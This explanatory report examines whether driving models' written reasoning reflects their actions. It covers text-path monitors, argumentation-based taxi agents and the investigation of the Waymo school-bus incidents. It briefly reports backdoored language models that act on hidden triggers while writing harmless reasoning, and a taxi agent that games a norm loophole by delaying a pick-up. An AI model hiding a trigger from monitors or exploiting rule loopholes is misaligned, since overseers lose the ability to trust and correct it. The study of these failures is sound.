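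AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but giving it a different decision had little effect on the path. Alpamayo 1.5's text matched less often but had more influence. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern when comparing ORION with Alpamayo 1.5. ORION scored highest for agreement between text and action, even though its text had no effect on its actions.

The text can match the path without having influenced it, because both depend on the same images. The same is true of arguments from a module that runs alongside a learned controller. Text can also influence a path that it doesn't describe correctly. For example, text that says to go left may move the path half a metre to the left, but the path may still end up on the right.

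*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports a result from other researchers, who disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1. The model's path deviated 5.3 times as much when its written reasoning also changed as when the reasoning stayed the same. This could mean that the reasoning affects the path, but a severe disturbance could also have caused both changes.

The low figures for Alpamayo also need some caution, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the sideways position of the path's end point, which can be misleading on a bend. Yu and colleagues show the path that went with the sentence about the trash bin. Within its lane, the car moves from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of centre, which matches "nudge left". But the lane bends to the right, so the path ends 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading and seems to contradict the sentence.

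### A monitor that compares text with path

Yu and colleagues wanted to use such comparisons while a vehicle is driving. They collected 150 sentences from Alpamayo 1.5, each paired with a path, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Annotators first judged whether each sentence was reliable. A sentence counted as reliable only if the images supported its premises, the manoeuvre was safe, and the premises justified the manoeuvre.

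A third of the sentences, 50 in all, failed. In 43 of them, the images didn't support a premise, such as a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was really in the next lane. Of the 75 sentences about keeping in lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. These rates don't apply to ordinary driving, because the group chose the scenes for variety, but they do show that an investigator shouldn't use such a sentence as evidence of what was on the road.

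Annotators judged that the path carried out the stated manoeuvre for 74 of the 100 reliable sentences and didn't for the other 26. Yu and colleagues then tested automatic monitors. The simplest monitor matches phrases in the text to labels for the vehicle's movements. In the others, a language model scores the match from 1 to 5. One version gives the model raw waypoints, which are positions relative to the car's original heading. Another adds the car's distance from the centre of its lane, taken from a detailed map.

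They report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of real mismatches that the monitor finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with raw waypoints | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with lane-relative evidence | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |

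The lane information improved the results for all three other language and decision models tested as judges. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms on bends.

Mismatched paths were also unsafe more often, at seven of 26, compared with two of the 74 that matched. With only nine unsafe paths, these proportions are uncertain, and one annotator labelled most of the pairs. Using the monitor also requires removing the unreliable sentences first, which people did by hand.

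Speed is a problem on the road because the model produces a new plan ten times a second. One judge took 3.75 seconds per plan, and a faster one took about a tenth of a second but had an F1 of only 0.65. Investigators could use the slower judges on a stored log. An alarm would show that the vehicle didn't do what its sentence described, so the sentence can't adequately explain the action. The absence of an alarm would be much less informative, since ORION's text might pass the same check.

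### Can training make the text faithful?

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves a model's performance, which it can do without being faithful. Oh and Lee similarly found that when models reason about alternatives before choosing an action, the reasoning mainly changes how often they choose each action and does little to connect their choices to what the images show.

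Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The paths often improved even when an annotator found the reasoning unchanged or worse. If driving can improve without better reasoning, rewarding good driving is unlikely to make the reasoning faithful.

They then trained their own planner. It writes a scene description (*z*₁), a justification (*z*₂) and a manoeuvre (*z*₃) before producing a path *a* from the observations *o*. In their strictest definition, the path depends on the observations only through these steps. For the last step, this means

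*p*(*a* | do(*z*₃ = *z*′), *o*, *z*₁, *z*₂) = *p*(*a* | *z*₃ = *z*′)

where "do" means that an experimenter sets the value. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the images would otherwise have led it to do.

Training a model directly to meet the strict definition is impractical, so Foutter and colleagues used a weaker requirement. They checked whether the two items in each of five pairs were consistent, such as the scene and its description, or the justification and the path. They proved that a model that meets the strict definition passes all five checks if the checks are perfect. But a model can also pass them all without meeting the definition, because it may compute its path in some other way.

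A smaller network, Pinocchio, learned to perform the checks by training on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pinocchio's scores became part of the planner's reward. Gemini also graded the final results on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, whereas the planners had trained on scenes from the United States.

| Reward used in training | Passed all five checks | Path matched the justification |
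|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of human driving only) | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Accurate path | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Accurate path, and reasoning that holds up when swapped with other reasoning | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning that agrees with an expert's | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's five checks | 61.4% | 71.1% |

With this improvement, the planner's paths were only about 4% less accurate than those of the planner trained for accuracy alone. But Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the planner may partly have learned to produce what Gemini rates highly. In a separate test, the group added hazards such as roadway fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their planner recognised the hazard and responded to it for the right reason in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes.

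Rewarding a network when its text and path agree does not ensure that the text is a cause of the path. The network can earn the reward by changing the path to follow the text, but it can earn the same reward by changing the text to describe the path.

Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding a model for agreement between its text and its path can also harm its reasoning. They asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what affects a car in a scene. Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with such a reward, answered 36.9% correctly, compared with 70.6% for the general model it came from and 45.8% for random guessing. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately, scored only 2.3 percentage points below the model it came from. They suggest that the reward for agreement discourages reasoning that doesn't fit familiar driving patterns. This hypothesis is based on three models with different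 rewards, and the group didn't retrain any of them to test it.

It is unclear whether Alpamayo-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues treat it as a model without this training, which would make it a useful comparison for Alpamayo 1.5. Yu and colleagues say it was trained with reinforcement learning to make its reasoning and actions agree. Unless the version that Manalu and colleagues tested lacked this training, the difference between the two models is weak evidence of how reinforcement learning affects the written reasoning.

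Written reasoning can also mislead people investigating software other than driving systems. Yu and colleagues cite work on language models in which monitors that read the reasoning noticed a change in behaviour much less reliably when the influence on the model was implicit than when it came from explicit instructions. They also cite work in which poisoned models, which someone had tampered with to respond to a hidden trigger, acted on the trigger while writing harmless-looking reasoning, so an investigator who suspected sabotage would learn little from reading it.

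### What written reasoning would need to match an argument record

An operative argument is one that the software used to select its action. A record of such an argument and a learned controller's written reasoning can both contain false premises, but the written reasoning may also differ from what the controller used to select its action.

| What an investigator needs | Record of operative arguments | Written reasoning |
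|---|---|---|
| The stated reason helped select the action | Yes by design, and a replay with an argument blocked can test it | Varies between models and perhaps between scenes |
| Objections and rejected options | Included if the software built them | Included only if the model happens to write them |
| Why one reason outweighed another | A recorded priority or rule | Often missing |
| True premises | No guarantee | No guarantee |

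To match the first guarantee, training would have to make the path follow the content of the text. Replacing "continue" with "brake" should make the car brake, while a paraphrase should leave the path unchanged, even in scenes unlike those in training. Foutter and colleagues' third reward in the table above was a step toward this because it tested the reasoning by swapping it. It hardly improved consistency over rewarding accurate paths alone, but they didn't measure whether the text had gained more influence over the path.

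The strict definition may be too strict for a sentence to meet. "Nudge left" doesn't specify how far the trash bin sticks out or where the lane bends, and a car can't steer without that information. It would be more practical for the text to determine the manoeuvre and the images to determine how to carry it out. Argument-based systems divide the work similarly when they use arguments to select braking and a conventional controller to operate the brakes.

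The text would also have to be complete. Suppose a car slows down because of a cyclist and a wet road, but its written reasoning mentions only the cyclist. That reasoning is true and may have influenced the path, but an engineer who relied on it would miss the other reason. Manalu and colleagues came close to testing for completeness when they digitally removed objects that the models had named in their text, between 104 and 164 per model. The new text consistently left out the removed object, although the new path didn't always carry out the manoeuvre in the new text. Researchers could look for missing reasons by removing objects that the text did *not* mention, since a change in the path would show that the text had left out something that mattered.

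Letting the text alone choose the manoeuvre would make the car less safe while so many sentences have unsupported premises. Currently, the text can report a vehicle in the car's lane when there is none, and the car can still follow a sensible path because the images also guide it. If the text alone decided, the car would brake for the imaginary vehicle. Engineers would therefore need to make the sentences more accurate before giving them more control.

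They also have a reason to remove the sentences altogether, because writing them takes time. Tang and colleagues describe models that learn from written reasoning in training and then drive with shortened text or none. In one model, OneVL, the intermediate steps are numbers inside the network instead of sentences. On a planning benchmark, OneVL took 4.46 seconds and scored slightly higher than a version that wrote its reasoning out, which took 6.58 seconds.

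## Can arguments be combined with a learned controller?

Engineers can keep a learned network and give a formal argument system a fixed part in the decision, rather than relying on the network to write its own reasons. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), describes the hope that written rules in such hybrids will provide transparency and sound inference, while learning copes with large and uncertain environments.

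Whether a hybrid gets both benefits depends on which part of the decision the arguments control. In an example adapted from the thesis, an automated taxi is driving through a city and a customer is waiting at the roadside. The law forbids stopping on the road. Taxis are exempt unless a nearby car park has free spaces, and one 40 metres ahead does. The taxi can stop beside the customer or drive on to the car park.

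| Design | What remains learned | What the argument record covers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception, argued decision | Turning sensor data into facts such as "a car park is near" | Every step from those facts to the manoeuvre |
| Argument-based supervisor | Choosing between manoeuvres | Which rules applied and why |
| Language model that proposes arguments | Writing the arguments, and usually estimating their strength | How the proposed arguments produced a verdict |

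### Arguing from learned facts

Suppose a perception network detects that the taxi is on a road and that a car park within 40 metres has at least ten free spaces. Written rules turn this into three arguments. Argument N is that the taxi must not stop on the road. T, "this vehicle is a taxi", attacks N, and P, "there is parking nearby", attacks T. Nothing attacks P, so the grounded extension is {P, N} and the taxi drives on. Without P, the extension would be {T} and the taxi could stop.

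The record covers the whole choice of manoeuvre, but a learned network still handles perception. If the network wrongly detects free spaces in a full car park, the record will contain a valid argument for driving there, based on a false premise. Alcaraz allows for a classifier or a language model to extract the facts, but warns that this takes more computing power and is harder to set up than simple formulas. The thesis tests its system in a simulated grid, where this problem doesn't arise.

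Learning also plays no part in the choice, so the designers have to anticipate every consideration that might matter. Rules that cover only the next action can permit a manoeuvre that leaves the taxi with no lawful option a minute later. Alcaraz raises this objection to earlier systems that select permitted actions in advance, and prefers to let the agent learn from the consequences of its actions.

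### Training a taxi with arguments

The system in the thesis, π-NoCCHIO, uses arguments to judge an agent during reinforcement learning. Designers supply the norms, such as a ban on speeding. Nobody can consult the interested parties (here the taxi company and the police) before every manoeuvre, so each has an "avatar", a small set of written rules that represents it. These rules turn facts into arguments for exceptions to a norm, and for exceptions to those exceptions.

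After each move, the software combines the avatars' arguments about each norm and computes the grounded extension. If the norm is in the extension and the taxi has broken it, the taxi receives a violation signal of −1.

When arguments from two avatars attack each other, a ranking of the avatars can break the tie. If it doesn't, the norm stays out of the extension and the software counts no violation. An unresolved dispute about the speed limit therefore has the same effect on training as a good reason to exceed it. For a safety rule, it would be more sensible to count a violation by default.

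The taxi learns two estimates for each action *a* in a situation *s*. *Q*_R(*s*, *a*) is the total reward it can expect, and *Q*_V(*s*, *a*) is the number of violations it can expect, written as a negative number. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward:

*B*(*s*) = argmaxₐ *Q*_V(*s*, *a*)

π(*s*) = argmax *Q*_R(*s*, *a*) over the actions *a* in *B*(*s*)

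The thesis gives these illustrative values for the waiting customer:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | +100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | +40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | +60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | +80 | −1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. If the software subtracted a penalty from the reward, a large enough reward could make a violation worthwhile. Keeping the two estimates separate prevents this. A more flexible agent accepts a small, fixed margin of expected violations in exchange for more reward.

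Alcaraz trained both versions for two million steps on a ten-by-ten grid. The norms banned speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road.

| Environment | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic version | Reward of 77, where 79 was the most possible without a violation |
| No time penalty before the pick-up | Maximum reward of 140.5 with no violations, but the taxi waited for an exception to the speed limit |
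| Random reimposition of the speed limit, as if by a human operator | The taxi obeyed the limit when it applied |
| Tempting shortcut across the pavement | Only the flexible version took it, at the cost of one violation |

These results show that an agent can learn from a signal that arguments produce. But both agents used arguments, and neither was compared with an agent trained on plain penalties, so we can't tell whether the arguments improved anything. A real taxi would also meet too many situations to store an estimate for each one, so a neural network would have to supply the estimates, and it would introduce its own errors.

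### What the supervisor can explain

After training, Alcaraz removes the avatars from the taxi to keep the parties' information private. If the taxi causes harm, investigators can reconnect the avatars and compute which norms applied at the time. In the waiting customer's case, this would show why the taxi had to drive on, but not why it chose 50 km/h over 30. The only record of that preference is that 60 is greater than 40, and those numbers summarise many trial journeys. Guessing that the taxi chose the faster speed to spare the customer a longer wait would be a post hoc explanation.

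The avatars can't fully explain a violation either. Suppose the taxi had stopped on the road. The reconnected avatars would show that it broke a rule, but they played no part in the decision. The taxi acted on its learned estimates, so investigators would need those too. If *Q*_V for stopping was 0, the taxi hadn't learned the rule for that situation. If it was −1 and every other action was at least as bad, the estimates predicted a violation whatever the taxi did. A total of −1 doesn't identify which rule would be broken, so it would help to learn a separate estimate for each rule, which Alcaraz describes as an option.

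A supervisor that operates while the taxi is driving would leave better evidence. In an earlier design by Neufeld and colleagues, a supervisor computes the permitted actions at each step, and the learned policy can choose only from those. If such a supervisor used arguments, an investigator could block an argument in a replay and see whether the permitted actions changed. But the policy's choice among the permitted actions would remain unexplained, and the supervisor could still approve an action that makes a later violation unavoidable.

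### Exceptions that the policy creates

In the second environment, the taxi learned to exploit a loophole by delaying the pick-up until evening so that it could drive fast. One rule treated a taxi with a passenger in the evening as late, and lateness could lift the speed limit. There was no penalty for waiting.

An argument record of the speeding would accurately state that it was evening and the taxi had a passenger, so the taxi counted as late and the speed limit did not apply. The record would not show that the taxi had waited in order to qualify for this exemption. Alcaraz calls such behaviour norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns to get around restrictions on going outside. An investigator may therefore have to examine decisions made well before the accident, even when the argument for the final decision is sound.

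To discourage norm avoidance, Alcaraz trains the agent to estimate whether its actions will bring an exception into force. This estimate, *Q*_D, is lower when an exception to norm *n* is more likely. The agent counts as responsible for the exception if it chose action *a* when some other action *x* was less likely to create it:

*Q*_D(*s*, *x*, *n*) > *Q*_D(*s*, *a*, *n*)

The thesis compares three methods based on this idea in six tiny worlds with no randomness. A policy that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one of the six, and the three methods did so in four, five and all six. But Alcaraz designed the worlds around the definition of norm avoidance, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the best method would work in traffic.

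### Learning the arguments from behaviour

The taxi experiments used handwritten arguments, but most passengers could not write an argument graph of their own views. Alcaraz therefore developed ARIA, an algorithm that infers a graph from records of past decisions. ARIA must be given the decision or norm to examine, and it searches for the facts that create exceptions.

ARIA starts with a single argument for the decision and adds attacks one at a time. It ranks graphs by how many of the recorded decisions they reproduce and breaks ties in favor of fewer attacks. To explain a particular decision, it keeps the arguments whose facts hold in that case and applies the methods of Fan and Toni and of Borg and Bex.

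On six standard data sets, ARIA's average accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 89.5% for a support vector machine, a common type of classifier. The lead comes entirely from a heart disease data set on which the support vector machine scored only 57.8%. On the other five, ARIA averaged 93.9% and the support vector machine 95.9%, a modest loss of accuracy given that ARIA produces a readable graph.

But a readable graph that predicts decisions well may still give the wrong reasons for them. Alcaraz tested two versions of ARIA on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom an autonomous car should spare in a crash. Each version predicted 98.4% of the test choices. In one scenario, the car could save two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally, and both graphs supported saving the two. One explanation was based on the legal crossing and the equal number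 of children on each side. The other was based only on the legal crossing, which nothing in its graph could override.

The graphs therefore differ on whether the number of children could have changed the decision, and they are equally accurate, so accuracy can't be used to tell which is right. Both are post hoc explanations of people's choices. If engineers used one as an avatar, its arguments would help to train new behaviour, but nobody would have written or approved them.

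### A language model as the source of arguments

A language model can save designers from writing the arguments by proposing them for each case, while a formal calculation decides between them. Many systems of this kind give each argument a strength from 0 to 1. In one common method, DF-QuAD, an argument starts with a base strength β. If its attackers have strengths *a*ᵢ and its supporters have strengths *s*ⱼ, then

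*g* = Π(1 − *a*ᵢ) − Π(1 − *s*ⱼ)

where a product with no terms equals 1. The argument's final strength is β + (1 − β)*g* if *g* is positive, and β + β*g* if it is negative.

Suppose the claim "stop beside the customer" has a base strength of 0.5, and the taxi stops if the final strength is at least 0.5. The model proposes a supporting argument, that stopping saves the customer a walk, with a strength of 0.6. It also proposes an attack, that there are free spaces 40 metres ahead, with a strength of 0.8. Then *g* = 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the claim's strength falls to 0.4 and the taxi drives on.

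If the model now adds that the car park is closed today, with a strength of 0.7, this attacks the argument about free spaces and reduces its strength from 0.8 to 0.24. The claim's *g* becomes 0.76 − 0.4 = 0.36, so the claim's strength rises to 0.68 and the taxi stops. The calculation is correct both times, but if the model invented the closure, the taxi has stopped for a false reason. The record still identifies the premise that changed the outcome, so an investigator can ask the operator whether the car park was open.

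The base strength can affect the decision more than any argument does. If a network sets it to 0.9, the two original arguments reduce it only to 0.72 and the taxi stops, even though on balance they weigh against stopping. The record would contain the 0.9 but no reason for it.

### When the framework helps and when it hurts

Most published tests of such systems involve text. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) used 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six collections of debates and discussions. The questions included whether an online reply changed someone's mind, which side won over more of an audience, and whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case.

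In Qnt-Arg, their main method for debates, a language model writes arguments from each speaker's viewpoint and rates the strength of the arguments and of the links between them. The claim's base strength comes from a decision model, a network that scores a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They also ran ArgLLM, a method that Freedman and colleagues proposed in 2025 for checking claims. It generates arguments for and against a claim and calculates the result in a similar way.

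| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 74.4% |
| Majority of five answers from the language model | 76.4% |
| Decision model alone | 77.0% |
| ArgLLM, one layer of arguments | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.6% |
| Qnt-Arg, one layer | 78.3% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers | 78.4% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers, neutral base strength of 0.5 | 74.8% |

ArgLLM did much worse than the same language model asked directly. The result may underestimate ArgLLM, which was designed to check claims, not judge debates, but it shows that adding a formal framework can make performance substantially worse.

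Qnt-Arg beat the decision model by 1.4 percentage points, or about 31 questions. That gain depended on starting from the decision model's own answer; with a neutral base strength, the arguments did worse than the decision model alone. They helped most when the decision model was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident, they corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

The formal calculation contributed to the accuracy, which fell from 78.4% to 75.1% when Han and colleagues gave a language model the same graph and scores and let it decide for itself. They also give an example in which the calculation can be checked, a debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The claim that the side in favour won had a base strength of 0.385. The full graph raised it to 0.526, which gave the correct prediction. With two rebuttals disconnected, it reached only 0.492, so the prediction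 depended on those rebuttals.

For fact-checking, the group built a second method, Qlt-Arg, which treats each retrieved passage as an argument. If two passages conflict, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other, and the grounded extension determines which passages to accept. A language model then gives the final answer. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline mentioned a burn, but the article below it attributed the hole to vomiting. The article scored 0.62 for credibility and the headline 0.40, so the software rejected the headline. The language model then changed its answer from yes to no, which was correct.

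The table gives accuracy with ten passages per question. ArgRAG is an earlier method that calculates the strength of a claim from retrieved passages.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with passages | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Decision model with passages | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Qlt-Arg on every question | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
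| Qlt-Arg only where it rejects a passage | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |

Qlt-Arg accepted every passage for 73% of the questions in CONFACT, 82% in AVeriTeC and 94% in DeepFact-Bench, so it often had nothing to contribute. Using it only for questions where it rejected a passage improved the results on AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench. But the group adopted this rule after seeing how the method behaved on the same data, and those two sets appear to have only about 200 questions each, judging by the percentages. If so, the half-point lead over the decision model on AVeriTeC amounts to one question.

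Qlt-Arg's record also can't show an investigator which passages produced the answer, only which ones the software accepted, because the language model receives the rejected passages too and can use them. On CONFACT, telling the model which passages the software had accepted, without their credibility scores, lowered its accuracy from 78.2% to 76.7%. The model evidently doesn't reason strictly from the accepted passages, as a logician would.

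None of this shows how such a system would drive, and it would probably be too slow. With eight speakers and two layers, Qnt-Arg makes 24 requests to a language model just to write the arguments. A more realistic approach would be to have a language model draft arguments in advance, which engineers would check and turn into fixed rules.

### Sharing the decision with people

In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) argue that the main benefit of combining language models with formal argumentation is that people can change the reasoning. In their proposal, the language model generates arguments, a separate program calculates which to accept, and each argument links to the text it came from. A user can add an argument, weaken one or dispute a link, and the program recalculates the result.

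Their example is a system that recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition (A₁) and the drug treats that condition effectively (A₂). A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication (A₃), which attacks A₂, and the system may then recommend avoiding the drug.

In this example, A₃'s attack on A₂ is valid in form but wrong in content. A contraindication makes a drug dangerous for a patient, not ineffective, so A₃ should attack the recommendation instead. The program takes the attacks as given, so it would still reject A₂. The physician would get a sensible recommendation, but its record would contain a false statement about the drug. Links to sources help people find invented premises, but the linked source may not support the argument.

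Vasileiou and colleagues present a research agenda and no experiments. They ask whether checking and correcting arguments would take longer than working alone, whether people and software together would make fewer errors than either separately, and how easily people could find mistakes. They also cite work in which language models did well on individual steps of preparing an argument but worse at chaining the steps together, which this design requires.

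A physician may have time to dispute a recommendation, but a passenger can't dispute an argument for braking when a collision is half a second away. People would have to challenge the avatars' rules, or any arguments drafted by a language model, before the journey. They could not challenge a learned preference for 50 km/h over 30 in the same way, because it has no premises.

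## Could investigators and courts use a recorded argument?

Investigators of robot accidents today have to work mainly from a log of events, an approach that follows aviation. Alan Winfield and colleagues describe how flight data recorders collect thousands of parameters, which investigators combine with interviews and company documents. In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, the ethical black box, which would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant parts of its internal state.

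### A staged accident with a working recorder

The RoboTIPS project, which develops the ethical black box, tests it by staging accidents and asking volunteers to investigate them. In February 2024 the project staged one with an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer lift with their arms. The exoskeleton's recorder stored 12 values once a second.

| Recorded values | Number | What they could show |
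|---|---|---|
| Readings from muscle sensors on both biceps and triceps | 4 | Whether the wearer was trying to move |
| Decision signals for the left and right elbow motors | 2 | Whether the software ordered a movement |
| Position, torque and temperature of each elbow | 6 | Whether the arm moved, and how hard |

In the story, Paul, a warehouse worker, is wearing the exoskeleton when he scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul goes back to work alone. A box then hits him in the face, and a second supervisor finds him unconscious. Paul says the exoskeleton stopped responding. A manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

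Volunteers played these people, as well as a paramedic and a manufacturer's representative. Only Paul knew the whole plot, so the others could give honest testimony about what they saw. The project team cut the exoskeleton's power during the scene, while Paul was not moving a box. Two investigators, who knew only what type of robot was involved, then inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the log.

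The investigators explained Paul's accident with high confidence, because every recorded value had dropped to zero when he fell. They could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which counts in Paul's favour, but a fault that day had kept the recorder from capturing the muscle data. Even a complete log might not have settled the question, because a shove can begin and end between two readings a second apart, and people can push with a shoulder instead of an arm.

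Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss. This is slightly too strong, because zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed, a possibility that emerged in the debriefing. They therefore recommend a "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is powered and working. In the story, the witnesses provided the missing support for a power loss, since Paul could not move his arms to protect his face and the paramedic found the frame stiff.

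The investigators had trouble understanding the muscle and control data and wanted software to plot or replay it. They also wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions, but they saw a risk in doing so, because a log is persuasive even though it is incomplete. This risk may be greater with an argument record, since most people find a sentence such as "the strip to the right is free" easier to believe than a column of numbers.

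Of the data this recorder stores, the two decision signals come closest to a reason, but they would show only that the software ordered an elbow to bend, not why. The device is simple enough that an engineer who knows the rule could probably work out the reason from the muscle reading stored beside the signal, but a robotaxi's decisions depend on far more inputs.

### A false answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs that signal other drivers to wait. The robotaxi then passed the bus, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

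The robotaxi sent Waymo's remote assistance service the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. It did not hit anyone. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the robotaxi moved.

The worker's answer was an input premise, one that the software took from a person instead of inferring it. An investigator can compare it with the video from the bus's cameras and find that it was false. Without the record of that one question and answer, the video would show only a robotaxi that stopped and then drove on, and investigators might have spent weeks looking for a fault in its perception software.

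The answer is less clear than it looks, however, because the prompt combined two questions. If *S* stands for "this is a school bus" and *A* for "its signals are active", the worker denied *S* ∧ *A*, and

¬(*S* ∧ *A*) is equivalent to ¬*S* ∨ ¬*A*

The worker may have thought that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or both. Each mistake suggests a different problem with the images or the worker's training. Two separate prompts would have left a better record of which mistake the worker made.

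It is also unclear what the software had already concluded. The robotaxi stopped before it asked for help, so something in its software favoured stopping. A justification structure could distinguish two possibilities:

| Before the answer | What "No" did | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The software could not tell whether the signals were active | Supplied a missing premise | Clearer images, better training, or a second worker's opinion |
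| The software had detected the extended stop arms | Defeated an argument for staying stopped | A rule that the car waits when the worker and the cameras disagree |

Neither repair would explain why the worker was wrong. For that, investigators need the images on the worker's screen, their arrival time, and an interview.

### The same manoeuvre with a different fault

Waymo's vehicles had passed school buses before, for another reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the account Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees vehicle recalls. Waymo designed its software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then determined that they might be in the way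 of the bus or another priority vehicle, and "reasoned" that they should move.

Nothing in the recall report shows that Waymo's software builds formal arguments, but its account translates easily into two of them:

- **Stay:** the school bus is flashing its lights, so remain stopped.
- **Move:** the car is obstructing a priority vehicle, so proceed.

The two arguments rebut each other. If Move has priority, the grounded extension is {Move} and the car passes the bus. If Stay has priority, it is {Stay} and the car waits. Waymo's fix, which it installed between 5 and 17 November 2025, in effect gave Stay priority.

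That fix could not have prevented the January incident if the software accepted the worker's answer that no school bus with active signals was present. The argument for Stay depends on such a bus being present, so without that premise it would fail however the arguments were ranked. The recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, concerned a conflict between two rules, while the January incident involved a false premise.

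The recall report also shows what engineers can find out without a justification structure. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and by October its engineers had identified the cause. But they had access to all the company's software and data, while an outside investigator has to take their account largely on trust.

### The state of the inquiries

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved its vehicles' behaviour and received no citations since March 2026.

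Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The installation ended less than two months after the first known case and nearly a year before the query, so most incidents could fall after the installation even if the weekly rate had dropped. A fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because the police issue them only for violations that somebody notices and reports.

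The later incidents may also have had several causes. If most of them began with the software trying to move the car out of the way, the fix failed. But the fix may have worked if most began with a wrong answer from a remote worker, and Waymo would then need another fix. Investigators need the premises behind each decision to tell these cases apart, and video from a bus cannot provide them.

The NTSB is conducting its own investigation, and its preliminary report does not state a probable cause. According to the trade publication School Bus Fleet, the detailed report will take one to two years from the start of the investigation in early 2026.

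NHTSA had already asked for reasons. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 3 December 2025, demands several kinds of evidence for each incident:

- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it
- all video of any remote assistance
- a rendering that shows the car's planned paths alongside its predictions for other road users
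- a "brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to the collision or possible violation

If the video does not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo must add views of the perception, planning or other elements that influenced the decision. A company that fails to respond can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The request for predictions is particularly useful because, if the software predicted that a stationary bus was about to pull out, an investigator could directly see the false premise behind Move. The written explanation is weaker evidence, because it would be post hoc unless Waymo's staff could tie each statement to something the software recorded at the time.

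### How investigators argue about causes

Investigators still have to turn the evidence from Austin into an argument about what caused the car to pass the bus. Why-because analysis, which Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies the counterfactual test to each link, but it also requires investigators to check whether all the factors behind an event were together enough to produce it. If the event could have failed to happen despite all of them, the investigators have missed a factor.

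Suppose investigators draw an arrow from "the worker answered No" to "the car drove past the bus". The car waited for an answer and moved after receiving one, which supports the arrow but does not prove causation. The autumn fault suggests another explanation, that the car would have moved anyway to get out of another vehicle's way. The investigators could replay the incident with the answer changed to "Yes". If the car stays where it is, the arrow passes the counterfactual test. They could then replay it with "No" and vary the traffic to find out whether the answer alone was sufficient.

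The debate has the same structure as the machine's arguments:

| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L | The car moved after the answer, so the answer caused it to move | |
| M | The car would have moved anyway to avoid obstructing another vehicle | L |
| P | In a replay with "Yes", the car stays stopped | M |

Nothing attacks P, and P defends L against M, so the grounded extension is {P, L}. Without the replay, M would be unanswered and the investigators could not accept L. The replay result in this example is invented.

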